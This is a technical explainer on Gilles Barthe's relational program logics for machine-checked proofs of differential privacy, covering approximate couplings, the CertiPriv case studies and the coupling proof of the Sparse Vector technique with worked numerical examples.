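# Gilles Barthe's program logics for proving differential privacy

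## What does differential privacy promise, and why prove it with a program logic?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a computation on personal data is almost as likely to produce any given result with one person's record in the data as without it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Programs usually achieve it by adding random noise to their results. From 2012 the computer scientist Gilles Barthe, then at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, and various co-authors developed program logics for proving it. A program logic is a set of rules for deriving facts about a program's behaviour from its text, and software can check each step of the derivation.

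Deleting names does not reliably protect people's privacy. Netflix once released anonymized film ratings from its subscribers, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov re-identified many of the records by matching them with public ratings on IMDB. In *Programming Language Techniques for Differential Privacy*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues trace such failures to wrong assumptions about what an attacker already knows. Differential privacy needs no such assumption because it is a property of the program alone.

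A randomized program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent inputs D and D′ and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adjacent inputs are two inputs that differ in one person's data. The set S can represent any consequence the person might fear from the publication, and ε limits how much more likely their participation makes it. For small ε, the factor exp(ε) is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows an increase of about a tenth. δ is roughly the probability that this bound fails, and is usually tiny and often zero. In *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*, Barthe, Köpf and colleagues let adjacency be any relation between inputs. Two graphs that differ in a single edge can then count as adjacent, which is useful when the secret is a link between two people.

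### A noisy count

The amount of noise a query needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that its true answer can change between adjacent inputs. Reed and Pierce, in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, give the example of counting the patients at a hospital who are over 40. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The exact count is still not safe to publish, because someone who knows the age of every patient except John Doe could work out whether he is over 40.

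The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose typical size is the query's sensitivity divided by ε. The discrete version returns the integer x with probability proportional to exp(−ε|x − r|/s), where r is the query's true answer and s is its sensitivity.

Suppose the count is 10 on one database and 11 on its neighbour, and ε = 0.5. The first database gives output x with probability c · exp(−0.5|x − 10|), and the second gives it with probability c · exp(−0.5|x − 11|). The constant c, about 0.245, is the same in both because the second distribution is the first moved up by 1.

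| Output | Probability if the count is 10 | Probability if the count is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.149 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.149 |
| 11 | 0.149 | 0.245 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 0.149 |
| 13 | 0.055 | 0.090 |

Dividing the first probability by the second gives exp(0.5 · (|x − 11| − |x − 10|)). An integer's distances to 10 and to 11 differ by exactly 1, so the ratio is exp(0.5), about 1.65, for every output up to 10 and exp(−0.5) for every output from 11 upward. No output is therefore more than about 1.65 times as likely under one database as under the other. The same bound holds for every set of outputs, because a set's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, so the noisy count is (0.5, 0)-differentially private. When δ is above zero, checking outputs one at a time is not enough, because many small excesses over the bound can add up to more than δ.

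An observer who knows that the true count is either 10 or 11, and who guesses 11 whenever the output is 11 or more, is right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. The noise also makes the answer less precise. About 96% of the noisy answers fall within 6 of the truth, which is a small error in a count of thousands but too large to be useful in a count of patients named John Doe. Scaling up the answer does not help. As Reed and Pierce point out, a query that returns 1,000 if John Doe is over 40 and 0 otherwise has sensitivity 1,000, so it needs a thousand times as much noise as a simple count.

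If the analyst asks for the count twice, with fresh noise each time, the probability of a pair of answers is the product of the two single probabilities. The ratio between the databases is then at most exp(0.5) · exp(0.5) = exp(1), about 2.72, so the two queries together have ε = 1. By the composition theorem, private steps run in sequence are private, with their ε values added up and their δ values added up. This also holds when the analyst chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. But a hundred such counts have ε = 50, and exp(50) is too large a factor to protect anyone.

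### Tools that rely on composition

Composition reduces many privacy proofs to keeping track of each step's privacy loss, and tools built from 2009 to 2011 automated this. *Privacy integrated queries* (McSherry, 2009) described PINQ, a platform on which analysts write queries in a language similar to the database language SQL. Every query that PINQ accepts is differentially private, even if the analyst is careless. PINQ relies on the known sensitivity of basic operations such as selecting and grouping records, on ready-made noisy sums and averages, and on composition theorems. Under one of these theorems, the total privacy loss of queries on disjoint parts of the data is the largest of their individual losses rather than their sum.

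Reed and Pierce moved the bookkeeping into the types of a functional programming language. An ordinary type records what kind of value a function takes and returns, and their types also record the function's sensitivity. Doubling a number has sensitivity 2. Returning the pair (x, x) also has sensitivity 2 if the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their components, because the function uses x twice. The type checker in effect counts uses, an idea from linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof consumes. The hospital query combines a filter and a size function, each of sensitivity 1, with a function that adds noise, and the type checker certifies the whole query as private without further help from the programmer. Some simple operations fall outside the scheme. For example, testing whether a number is greater than zero has no finite sensitivity,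 because an arbitrarily small change in the number can flip the answer.

Both systems took the basic mechanisms as given. In Reed and Pierce's language, the noise-adding function comes with its type already attached, and the argument that Laplace noise is private is made on paper. This is reasonable if someone has checked that argument and the program is built only from standard mechanisms. Barthe and colleagues also wanted to handle programs for which this approach fails, including programs that are private only with δ above zero and randomized algorithms that use no standard mechanism. Proving such a program private requires reasoning about the probabilities that the code itself computes. They also wanted to prove the Laplace mechanism correct instead of assuming it. In exchange, they gave up some automation, since proofs in the new logic generally need a person to guide them, while the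 earlier tools work mostly unaided.

### From one run to two

The classical way to reason about code is Hoare logic, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Its statements are triples of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. A triple holds if every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition ends, when it ends at all, in a state satisfying the postcondition. Take the program

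    y ← x + 1
    z ← 2 · y

with the precondition x ≥ 0 and the postcondition z ≥ 2. The proof works backwards. For z to be at least 2 after the second line, y must be at least 1 before it; for y to be at least 1 after the first line, x must be at least 0 before it, and the precondition guarantees that.

This program has sensitivity 2, meaning that if x changes by at most 1, then z changes by at most 2. Sensitivity is a relational property because it compares two runs of the program, and no triple about a single run expresses it.

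Differential privacy is relational too. It compares a program's runs on adjacent databases, and no condition on single runs can replace that comparison. Let a run be an input together with the output distribution it produces, and suppose a program were private exactly when all its runs satisfied some condition. A program that always prints 0 is private, and so is one that always prints 1, so every run of either program satisfies the condition. But each run of a program that prints 1 if John Doe is in the database and 0 if not is also a run of one of these constant programs. All its runs therefore satisfy the condition, even though the program is not private, because it reveals whether John Doe is in the database.

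Other properties have the same form. *Probabilistic couplings for cryptography and privacy* (Barthe, 2016) lists monotonicity, where a larger input gives a larger output, and non-interference, where equal public inputs give equal public outputs, so secret inputs do not affect public outputs.

Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, supplied a version of Hoare logic for statements of this kind. A judgment in it has the form

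c₁ ∼ c₂ : Ψ ⇒ Φ,

where c₁ and c₂ are programs and Ψ and Φ are relations between two memories, a memory being the values of all the variables at one moment. The judgment holds if, whenever the two programs start in memories related by Ψ and both terminate, their final memories are related by Φ. Writing x⟨1⟩ for the value of x in the first run and x⟨2⟩ for its value in the second, one can state the sensitivity of the two-line program directly. Both copies run the same code, Ψ is |x⟨1⟩ − x⟨2⟩| ≤ 1, and Φ is |z⟨1⟩ − z⟨2⟩| ≤ 2. The proof goes through both copies in step. After the first line the two values of y still differ by at most 1, and after the second line the two values of z differ by at most 2. At no point does it matter what x is.

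Benton was interested in compilers, where c₁ and c₂ are usually different programs. If c₁ is the original program, c₂ is its optimized version, and equal starting memories always lead to equal results, then the optimization is safe. The same rules can express that a program keeps secrets out of its public outputs. But they apply only to deterministic programs, so they don't cover programs that add noise.

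### pRHL and the crisis of rigour in cryptography

The extension to randomized programs came from cryptography. Zanella, Barthe and colleagues (2009) opened a talk on *CertiCrypt* by quoting a warning from the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway that their field "may be approaching a crisis of rigor". They also cited Shai Halevi's acknowledgment that cryptographers produce more proofs than they carefully verify and that some published proofs are wrong. Halevi, himself a cryptographer, had called for software to take over the checking.

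*Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin, 2009) presented CertiCrypt, a framework inside the proof assistant Coq, as a first step towards such software. Coq turns every finished proof into an object that a small program, the kernel, checks independently. A reader who trusts the kernel has to examine only the statement of a theorem, not its proof (Zanella Béguelin, 2010, *Formal Certification of Game-Based Cryptographic Proofs*). This matters most when proofs are long and few people can referee them. The CertiCrypt proof for OAEP, a widely used padding scheme for encryption, also gave a better security bound than the published ones.

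CertiCrypt is built around probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL). Its judgments look like Benton's, but a randomized program produces a distribution over final memories instead of a single memory, so the postcondition has to relate two distributions. pRHL relates them through a coupling, a joint distribution over pairs of memories whose marginals are the two distributions. A judgment holds if, for every two starting memories related by Ψ, some coupling of the two final distributions puts all its weight on pairs that satisfy Φ.

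A one-bit cipher shows how this works. The program draws a random key bit k and publishes k if the message bit is 0, or the opposite of k if the message bit is 1. Let the message be 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, and pair the random draws so that the second key is the opposite of the first. Each key on its own is still a fair coin toss, so this pairing is a valid coupling. The two published bits are equal in every pair. The published bit therefore has the same distribution for both messages, so it reveals nothing about which one was encrypted.

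Longer security proofs chain such steps together. The designer describes an attack as a game, which is a small randomized program. In one such game, an adversary submits two messages, receives the encryption of one chosen by coin toss, and guesses which one it was. The proof then rewrites the game in steps. In Zanella Béguelin's proof for the ElGamal encryption scheme, the adversary in the final game receives a random value independent of the coin toss, so it wins with probability exactly 1/2. Relational logic justifies the rewriting steps that leave the outcome's distribution unchanged. The adversary's chances of winning the first and final games differ by at most its chance of solving a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

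The reasons for machine-checking also apply to privacy. Barthe and colleagues describe the probabilistic reasoning behind private algorithms as intricate and error-prone, and they add in a later survey that checking by hand becomes unworkable as programs grow. pRHL, however, had to be adapted. Proving in pRHL that the noisy count is private would require a coupling in which the two outputs always agree, which exists only if the two distributions are identical. Here they differ, since the output 10 has probability 0.245 on one database and 0.149 on the other. pRHL therefore covers only the case ε = δ = 0, in which adjacent databases produce exactly the same distribution of results. Any two databases are linked by a chain of adjacent ones, so a program that was private in this sense would give the same distribution on every database and would be useless for statistics. For this reason, CertiPriv,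 the framework that Barthe and colleagues built on CertiCrypt, uses a logic called apRHL, which relaxes the comparison by a factor exp(ε) and an amount δ.

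## How does relational Hoare logic prove that a program is private?

apRHL keeps the form of pRHL's judgments but replaces exact couplings with approximate ones. A proof still goes through both runs of the program in step, and it also adds up the privacy cost of each instruction.

### Exact and approximate couplings

The proof for the one-bit cipher paired two fair coins so that they always landed on opposite sides. Two fair coins can also be paired so that they always agree or are independent. Hsu explains in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) that whoever writes the proof can choose the most convenient coupling, because privacy depends only on the two separate distributions.

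If one of the coins is slightly biased, no coupling makes them always agree. An approximate coupling allows for such differences by using two joint distributions, or witnesses, instead of one. *Beyond Differential Privacy* (Barthe and Olmedo, 2013) gave the definition that later papers adopted. This definition uses the ε-distance from a distribution μ₁ to a distribution μ₂, which is the largest value of μ₁(S) − exp(ε) · μ₂(S) over all sets S. If this distance is at most δ, then μ₁ and μ₂ satisfy the inequality in the definition of differential privacy.

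An (ε, δ)-approximate coupling of μ₁ and μ₂ for a relation R consists of a left witness μL and a right witness μR, both distributions over pairs, such that:

- both witnesses put all their weight on pairs that satisfy R;
- the first marginal of μL is μ₁, and the second marginal of μR is μ₂;
- the ε-distance from μL to μR is at most δ.

Each witness needs only one correct marginal. If the two witnesses are identical, they form an ordinary coupling. The original 2012 definition used a single witness, and both of its marginals could fall short of the true distributions, within the factor exp(ε) and the amount δ.

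Gaboardi and Stoughton, in their lecture slides *Differential Privacy*, give an example with two distributions over two-bit strings, where R is equality:

| Pair | Left witness | Right witness |
|---|---|---|
| (00, 00) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (01, 01) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (10, 10) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (11, 11) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Only the pair (00, 00) has more weight on the left, by a factor of 1.25. Since exp(0.3) is about 1.35, this is a (0.3, 0)-approximate coupling. A smaller ε requires a larger δ. With ε = 0.1, δ must be at least 0.25 − exp(0.1) · 0.20, or about 0.029, and with ε = 0 it must be at least 0.05.

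### Reading a judgment

An apRHL judgment has the form

c₁ ∼(ε, δ) c₂ : Ψ ⇒ Φ.

The judgment holds if, for every two starting memories related by Ψ, the two distributions of final memories have an (ε, δ)-approximate coupling for Φ. The early papers use α = exp(ε) in place of ε.

A program c with output x is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when the judgment holds with c on both sides, adjacency as the precondition Ψ, and x⟨1⟩ = x⟨2⟩ as the postcondition Φ. If the judgment holds, both witnesses put all their weight on output pairs of the form (v, v). The left witness has the correct first marginal, so its weight on (v, v) is the probability that the first run outputs v. Likewise, the right witness's weight on (v, v) is the probability that the second run outputs v. The ε-distance between the witnesses on these pairs is therefore the ε-distance between the two output distributions, and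 the inequality of differential privacy follows for every set S. Conversely, if the program is private, placing each output distribution on the pairs (v, v) gives two valid witnesses.

The equality describes the coupling, not what an observer would see. Two real runs with independent noise usually print different numbers.

### The rules

For an assignment x ← e, the proof works backwards, as in ordinary Hoare logic. Φ holds after the assignment if it held before with e⟨1⟩ in place of x⟨1⟩ and e⟨2⟩ in place of x⟨2⟩. The privacy parameters (ε, δ) are (0, 0) because the assignment involves no randomness.

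Sampling from the Laplace mechanism does have a privacy cost. Laplace(r, s) is the discrete Laplace distribution with centre r and scale s. If r⟨1⟩ and r⟨2⟩ differ by at most k, and both runs draw x from Laplace(r, k/ε), then x⟨1⟩ = x⟨2⟩ holds afterwards at cost (ε, 0). The reason is the same as for the noisy count, with k in place of 1. The proof can then treat the noisy values as equal.

The sequence rule joins two steps through an intermediate relation Θ. If

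c ∼(ε, δ) c : Ψ ⇒ Θ and c′ ∼(ε′, δ′) c′ : Θ ⇒ Φ,

then

c; c′ ∼(ε + ε′, δ + δ′) c; c′ : Ψ ⇒ Φ.

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, point out that this generalizes the composition theorem, which covers the case where the first step's outputs are equal. In apRHL, Θ can be any relation. For example, computing an exact sum is not private for any finite ε unless δ is 1, so the composition theorem gives no useful bound for a program that starts this way. In apRHL, this step has ε = 0 and δ = 0, and Θ is the relation that the two sums are close.

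The rule for conditionals applies when both runs are certain to take the same branch. A test on a noisy value that is already equal in both runs meets this condition, but a test on raw private data generally does not. The proof then establishes the judgment for each branch separately, and the larger of the two privacy-loss bounds applies to the whole conditional.

For loops, the two runs must take the same number of iterations, at most n, where n is known in advance. The proof needs an invariant, a relation that holds before the loop and that every iteration preserves. If each iteration has privacy parameters (ε, δ), the loop has parameters (nε, nδ). If the parameters vary between iterations, they add up.

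### A noisy sum, line by line

One of the programs that Barthe and colleagues verify is PARTIALSUM, which adds up a list a and releases the total with noise:

    1  total ← 0
    2  i ← 0
    3  while i < length(a):
    4      total ← total + a[i]
    5      i ← i + 1
    6  draw x from Laplace(total, b/ε)

Two lists are adjacent if they have the same length and differ in at most one position, by at most b. For example, [3, 5, 2] and [3, 6, 2] are adjacent when b = 1.

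| After | total in run 1 | total in run 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iteration 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Iteration 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Iteration 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The proof has to cover every pair of adjacent lists. After line 2, the assignment rule gives total = 0 and i = 0 in both runs.

A suitable loop invariant is that i⟨1⟩ = i⟨2⟩ and that total, in each run, is the sum of the first i entries of that run's list. The lists have equal length, so both runs leave the loop at the same time. Line 4 adds the next entry and line 5 advances the index, which preserves the invariant with no privacy loss. An invariant that only required the sums to differ by at most b would not be enough, because the sums might already differ by b when the next entries differ too.

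When the loop ends, total is the sum of the whole list in each run. The lists differ in at most one entry, so

|total⟨1⟩ − total⟨2⟩| ≤ b.

This holds with parameters (0, 0) however long the lists are. The Laplace rule with k = b then gives x⟨1⟩ = x⟨2⟩ after line 6 with parameters (ε, 0). By the sequence rule, the whole program has parameters (ε, 0) and is therefore (ε, 0)-differentially private. For the two example lists and ε = 0.5, line 6 draws from the two distributions of the noisy count, centred on 10 and 11.

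The choice of b determines what the guarantee protects. With b = 1, it hides a change of one unit in one entry. If entries range from 0 to 10 and the whole entry is secret, b must be 10, and the program needs ten times as much noise.

### What CertiPriv proved

Barthe and colleagues presented CertiPriv in 2012 with Coq proofs for the Laplace and Exponential mechanisms, streaming sums and minimum vertex cover. The 2013 journal version added the Gaussian mechanism, a k-median algorithm and an asymmetric version of the logic.

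The Exponential mechanism chooses one item from a set, with probability proportional to exp(ε · score). It is useful when the answer is not a number. Suppose one person's data changes each score by at most 1. Each item's weight then changes by a factor of at most exp(ε). The mechanism divides by the total of all weights, which can change by another factor of exp(ε), so the mechanism is 2ε-differentially private. With Laplace noise, the total weight is the same wherever the noise is centred, so the guarantee is ε-differential privacy.

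Gaussian noise centred at r gives x a probability proportional to exp(−(x − r)²/σ). Far from the centre, the ratio between the two runs' probabilities grows without limit, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. If the centres are k apart, the ratio exceeds exp(ε) only when the noise goes beyond (σε − k²)/(2k) in one direction. The rule requires δ to be at least the probability that the noise goes beyond this threshold in that direction.

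The streaming example publishes a running total after each of n entries. Adding fresh noise to every total is accurate, but the privacy loss is nε. Adding noise to each entry before summing gives a privacy loss of ε, but the errors accumulate. A method by Chan and colleagues splits the list into chunks and computes each total from one noisy sum per finished chunk plus the noisy entries of the current chunk. With 10,000 entries in chunks of 100, the last total contains about 200 noise terms instead of 10,000, and the privacy loss is 2ε. The basic loop rule would add 2ε for every chunk. Barthe and colleagues use a refined rule that counts only the chunk where the two lists differ, since both runs process identical data in all the others.

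The private k-median problem is to place k facilities close to a set of clients while hiding whether any one client is in the set. An algorithm by Gupta and colleagues improves a starting solution through T swaps and then picks one of the solutions it has found. It chooses each swap and the final solution with a version of the Exponential mechanism, which makes T + 1 choices in total. If D is the largest distance between two points, each choice is 2εD-differentially private, so by the basic loop and sequence rules the whole algorithm is 2εD(T + 1)-differentially private.

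The vertex cover proof is harder. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, and the secret is whether any particular edge exists. Publishing a small cover would reveal that no two vertices outside it share an edge. Another algorithm by Gupta and colleagues instead publishes an ordering of all the vertices, which determines which endpoint covers each edge. It draws the vertices one by one, each with probability proportional to its number of remaining edges plus a weight that grows during the run.

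Let G₂ be the graph G₁ with one extra edge between vertices t and u. The extra edge makes the algorithm more likely to draw t or u on G₂, so until it draws one of them, each draw is slightly more likely on G₁. Over the whole run, the ratios of these draws' probabilities on G₁ to those on G₂ multiply to at most exp(ε). The draw that picks t or u is more likely on G₂, by a factor of at most exp(ε/4). That draw also removes the extra edge, so the rest of the run has the same distribution on both graphs.

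The 2012 logic is symmetric, so at each step a single number must bound the probability ratio in both directions. The proof has to multiply exp(ε) by exp(ε/4), which gives a privacy bound of 5ε/4. In the asymmetric logic, each judgment bounds only one direction, as in the two-witness definition above. One proof shows that an ordering is at most exp(ε) times as likely on G₁ as on G₂, and a separate proof gives a bound of exp(ε/4) in the other direction. Together they show that the algorithm is (ε, 0)-differentially private, which matches the bound that Gupta and colleagues had proved by hand.

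Coq checked all these case studies and the soundness of every rule they use. The Coq proofs assume some axioms, which link their representation of probabilities to the real numbers. By contrast, Hsu's later thesis on these logics presents its proofs on paper. Hsu notes that prototypes in the proof assistant EasyCrypt can check versions of these proofs but do not match the logics exactly.

### What the theorems assume

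These theorems are about a mathematical model of programs in which arithmetic is exact and all distributions are discrete, so Laplace noise takes whole-number values. Real code often uses floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. Rounding can make a particular output possible when the true answer is 10 but impossible when it is 11. Anyone who sees that output can then rule out 11, even though the program is private in the model.

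The model also assumes that an observer sees only the final output. Barthe and colleagues give the example of a program that returns the same value whenever it halts. It halts with probability 1 on one input and 1/2 on an adjacent input, and otherwise loops forever. Because these probabilities differ by a factor of 2, the program meets their definition with δ = 0 and any ε of at least ln 2. But someone who can tell that the program will never halt knows which of the two inputs it had. No finite ε allows this with δ = 0, because looping forever has probability 0 on one input and 1/2 on the other. Treating non-termination as an output means raising δ by the difference in halting probability, here 1/2, which leaves almost no guarantee.

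The core rules exclude this case for ordinary programs because the loop rule requires a fixed bound on the number of iterations. The rules still allow timing leaks, in which private data affects how long a program runs. Barthe and colleagues consider separate countermeasures a better remedy than treating running time as part of the output, although CertiCrypt already had a way to count a program's steps.

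### Other privacy definitions and verified samplers

Barthe and Olmedo showed that the ε-distance belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to the ratio of two probabilities and takes the average:

Σ μ₂(a) · f(μ₁(a)/μ₂(a)).

The f-divergence with f(t) = max(t − exp(ε), 0) is the ε-distance. Other choices of f give statistical distance, relative entropy and Hellinger distance, which cryptographers had recently used to analyse a family of ciphers that includes AES. All of these support a sequence rule in which the distances add up, and Barthe and Olmedo built the logic fpRHL on that fact.

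A different measure can also give better bounds for long computations, where adding up ε values is often too pessimistic. Mironov proposed one such measure in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017). For a chosen order α > 1, this definition requires

1/(α − 1) · log Σ μ₂(a) · (μ₁(a)/μ₂(a))^α ≤ ρ.

The ρ values add up under composition. A program that satisfies the definition is also (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), for any δ between 0 and 1.

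Suppose an analyst releases 100 counts, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. Each count has ρ = α/200, so the 100 counts together have ρ = α/2. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the best choice of α is about 6.3, which gives ε ≈ 5.8. Converting each count to (ε, δ)-differential privacy separately, with δ = 10⁻⁸, and then applying the composition theorem gives ε ≈ 61 for the same total δ.

Sato's *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) machine-checks this theory for continuous distributions, which CertiPriv excludes. The library covers composition, the Gaussian mechanism and several conversions to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. It also contains what Sato calls a rough evaluation of stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian noise, a common way to train machine-learning models on private data. Unlike apRHL, it works directly with distributions and has no program logic. Continuous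 models can also help with real code. For example, Sato notes that Mironov used an ideal continuous mechanism to verify a secure floating-point version of Laplace noise.

In CertiPriv, drawing Laplace noise is a single instruction that has the right distribution by definition. A real program has to produce that noise from random bits, and a mistake there can break the privacy guarantee. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), by Tristan and colleagues, presents SampCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean. They proved that their sampling algorithms produce exactly the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions, and they proved privacy results for δ = 0 and for zero-concentrated differential privacy, a close relative of Mironov's definition. The proofs let them optimize the samplers aggressively without risking privacy, and the code they extracted from Lean runs faster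 than an earlier discrete Gaussian sampler by Canonne and colleagues. Users still have to trust the extraction step and the computer's source of random bits.

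## How do couplings handle algorithms that composition cannot?

Adding up the privacy costs of a program's steps always gives a valid bound, but for some programs the bound is far too high. The best-known example is Above Threshold, the core of the Sparse Vector technique. Suppose an analyst has a list of diseases and wants to find the first one that at least 100 patients in a database have. Each query qᵢ counts the patients with one disease, so it has sensitivity 1, but a patient with many diseases affects many of the counts. For a database d, a public threshold t and n queries, the program is:

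    1  i ← 1
    2  r ← n + 1
    3  draw T from Laplace(t, 2/ε)
    4  while i ≤ n:
    5      draw S from Laplace(qᵢ(d), 4/ε)
    6      if T ≤ S and r = n + 1: r ← i
    7      i ← i + 1
    8  return r

It returns the position of the first query whose noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, or n + 1 if there is none.

The noise on the threshold corresponds to a privacy parameter of ε/2, and the noise on each answer to ε/4. Under the basic Laplace rule, making the noisy answers equal in both runs adds ε/4 to the total privacy parameter for each query, which comes to 250 for 1,000 queries with ε = 1. Yet the program is (1, 0)-differentially private, however long the list is, because it publishes only one position and none of the noisy answers. Sparse Vector runs the program k times to find k such queries, for a total privacy parameter of kε.

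This guarantee is hard to prove correctly. Hsu counts at least six variants of Sparse Vector that researchers thought they had proved private, and later work found mistakes in four of them. Barthe and colleagues had long believed that coupling-based methods could not handle such proofs. They found a coupling-based proof after the privacy researcher Aaron Roth challenged them to verify Sparse Vector, and published it in 2016 with an extended logic, apRHL⁺.

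### The new rules

The first new rule allows a proof to treat one output value at a time. To show that x⟨1⟩ = x⟨2⟩ with parameters (ε, δ), it is enough to show, for each value v, that

x⟨1⟩ = v ⇒ x⟨2⟩ = v

with parameters (ε, δᵥ), where the δᵥ add up to at most δ. Each of these judgments implies that the first run outputs v with probability at most exp(ε) times that of the second run, plus δᵥ. Adding up these inequalities over any set of outputs gives the definition of differential privacy. The ε values do not add up, because the same factor exp(ε) multiplies every term. Each output can therefore have its own coupling, which incurs a cost only at the steps that matter for that output.

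The second rule generalizes the one for Laplace noise. Suppose the two runs draw x from Laplace(m₁, s) and Laplace(m₂, s). For any whole number k, there is a coupling with

x⟨2⟩ = x⟨1⟩ + k at cost |k + m₁ − m₂|/s.

As with the noisy count, this holds because the distance from x to m₁ and the distance from x + k to m₂ differ by at most |k + m₁ − m₂|.

Setting k = 0 gives the basic rule, which makes the samples equal. Setting k = m₂ − m₁ gives both runs the same noise, which adds no privacy loss, and the noisy values differ by exactly as much as the true ones.

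The proof also needs rules for conditionals in which the two runs take different branches. pRHL already had such rules, but apRHL had never needed them.

### The proof for Above Threshold

For any two adjacent databases d₁ and d₂ and each output v, the proof requires an ε-approximate coupling in which the run on d₂ returns v whenever the run on d₁ does.

The proof first couples the noisy thresholds. Both runs draw T around the same centre t, so a shift of k = 1 gives T⟨2⟩ = T⟨1⟩ + 1 with a privacy loss of ε/2. The shift provides a margin for the queries before position v. It isn't needed to protect the threshold t, which is public.

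For those queries, the coupling uses the same noise in both runs, at no cost. The true answers differ by at most 1, so S⟨2⟩ ≤ S⟨1⟩ + 1. If the first run's answer falls short of its threshold, then

S⟨2⟩ ≤ S⟨1⟩ + 1 < T⟨1⟩ + 1 = T⟨2⟩,

and the second run's answer falls short too. If the first run's answer reaches the threshold before position v, the first run does not return v, and there is nothing left to prove.

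At query v, the coupling shifts the answer, so that S⟨2⟩ = S⟨1⟩ + 1. The cost is |1 + qᵥ(d₁) − qᵥ(d₂)| · ε/4, which is at most 2 · ε/4 = ε/2. If the first run's answer reaches its threshold, then

S⟨2⟩ = S⟨1⟩ + 1 ≥ T⟨1⟩ + 1 = T⟨2⟩,

so the second run also returns v. Later queries cannot change r, and the coupling gives them the same noise at no cost. The total is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. For the output n + 1, no answer has to reach the threshold, so ε/2 is enough.

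Here is one pair of coupled runs with ε = 1, t = 100 and v = 3:

| Draw | True values in runs 1 and 2 | Noisy values in runs 1 and 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100, 100 | 98, 99 | 0.5 |
| Query 1 | 90, 91 | 97, 98 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 95, 94 | 93, 92 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 101, 100 | 99, 100 | 0.5 |

Both runs return 3. A list with a thousand more queries before the third would add a thousand rows with cost 0.

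### A variant that is not private

Some versions of the algorithm release the noisy answer S that reached the threshold. The proof must then also show that S⟨1⟩ = S⟨2⟩ at the critical query, but the coupling sets S⟨2⟩ = S⟨1⟩ + 1. Making the two answers equal instead does not work either. If S⟨1⟩ = T⟨1⟩, the answer reaches the threshold in the first run but not in the second, where the threshold is 1 higher.

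This does not show that the variant leaks, because another proof might succeed. But Lyu, Su and Li analysed the published variants in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) and found that most are not private. Albarghouthi and Hsu cite that analysis for this flaw in *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2018) and state that reusing the noisy answer is not private.

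A short calculation confirms this for a version that returns both the position and the noisy answer. Let t = 0, and suppose that adding one patient raises each of the first m answers from 0 to 1 and leaves the last answer at 0. The output "position m + 1, noisy answer 0" is possible only if T was at most 0. For any such T, a noisy answer centred on 0 is exp(ε/4) times as likely to fall below T as one centred on 1. All m noisy answers must fall below T, so this output is exp(mε/4) times as likely without the patient as with them. For ε = 1 and m = 1,000, the factor is exp(250), so this version does have the privacy loss of 250.

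Drawing a new noisy answer from Laplace(qᵣ(d), 1/ε) after the loop fixes the problem. By then r is the same in both runs, so the basic Laplace rule applies. This step adds ε to the privacy bound, so the whole program is (2ε, 0)-differentially private.

Other variants fail for different reasons. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) shows that one family of algorithms is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. The privacy guarantee claimed for these algorithms did not depend on the number of answers above or below the threshold, and researchers had used them to select features for machine learning and to generate synthetic data. Testing can also help find such errors. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) reports running a testing tool on the main incorrect variants and on a correct version, which passed.

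### Noise that is not private by itself

The same rules prove that a program for the Exponential mechanism is private. The earlier proof, in CertiPriv, worked directly with the mechanism's probabilities. The new proof is for a loop that adds random noise to each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest noisy score. The noise is never negative and takes the value z with probability proportional to exp(−εz/2).

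Adding such one-sided noise to a score is not (ε, 0)-differentially private for any finite ε. If the score is 10 on one database and 11 on the other, a noisy score of 10 is possible only on the first. The composition theorem does not apply because the individual steps are not private, but couplings can still prove that the whole algorithm is.

The proof fixes a candidate v and gives every other candidate the same noise in both runs, so their noisy scores rise by at most 1 from the first run to the second. It couples v's noise so that v's noisy score rises by exactly 1. If v wins in the first run, it therefore also wins in the second. Since the true scores differ by at most 1, v's noise changes by at most 2, which adds at most 2 · ε/2 = ε to the privacy bound. With ordinary Laplace noise, the program is Report Noisy Max, and the same proof applies.

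Barthe and colleagues present the loop as an implementation of the Exponential mechanism, but their output distributions differ. With continuous noise and two candidates whose scores are 2/ε apart, the lower-scoring one is selected with probability about 0.18 in the loop and 0.27 under the mechanism. The privacy proof is valid for the loop as written.

### Accuracy, long loops and interactive queries

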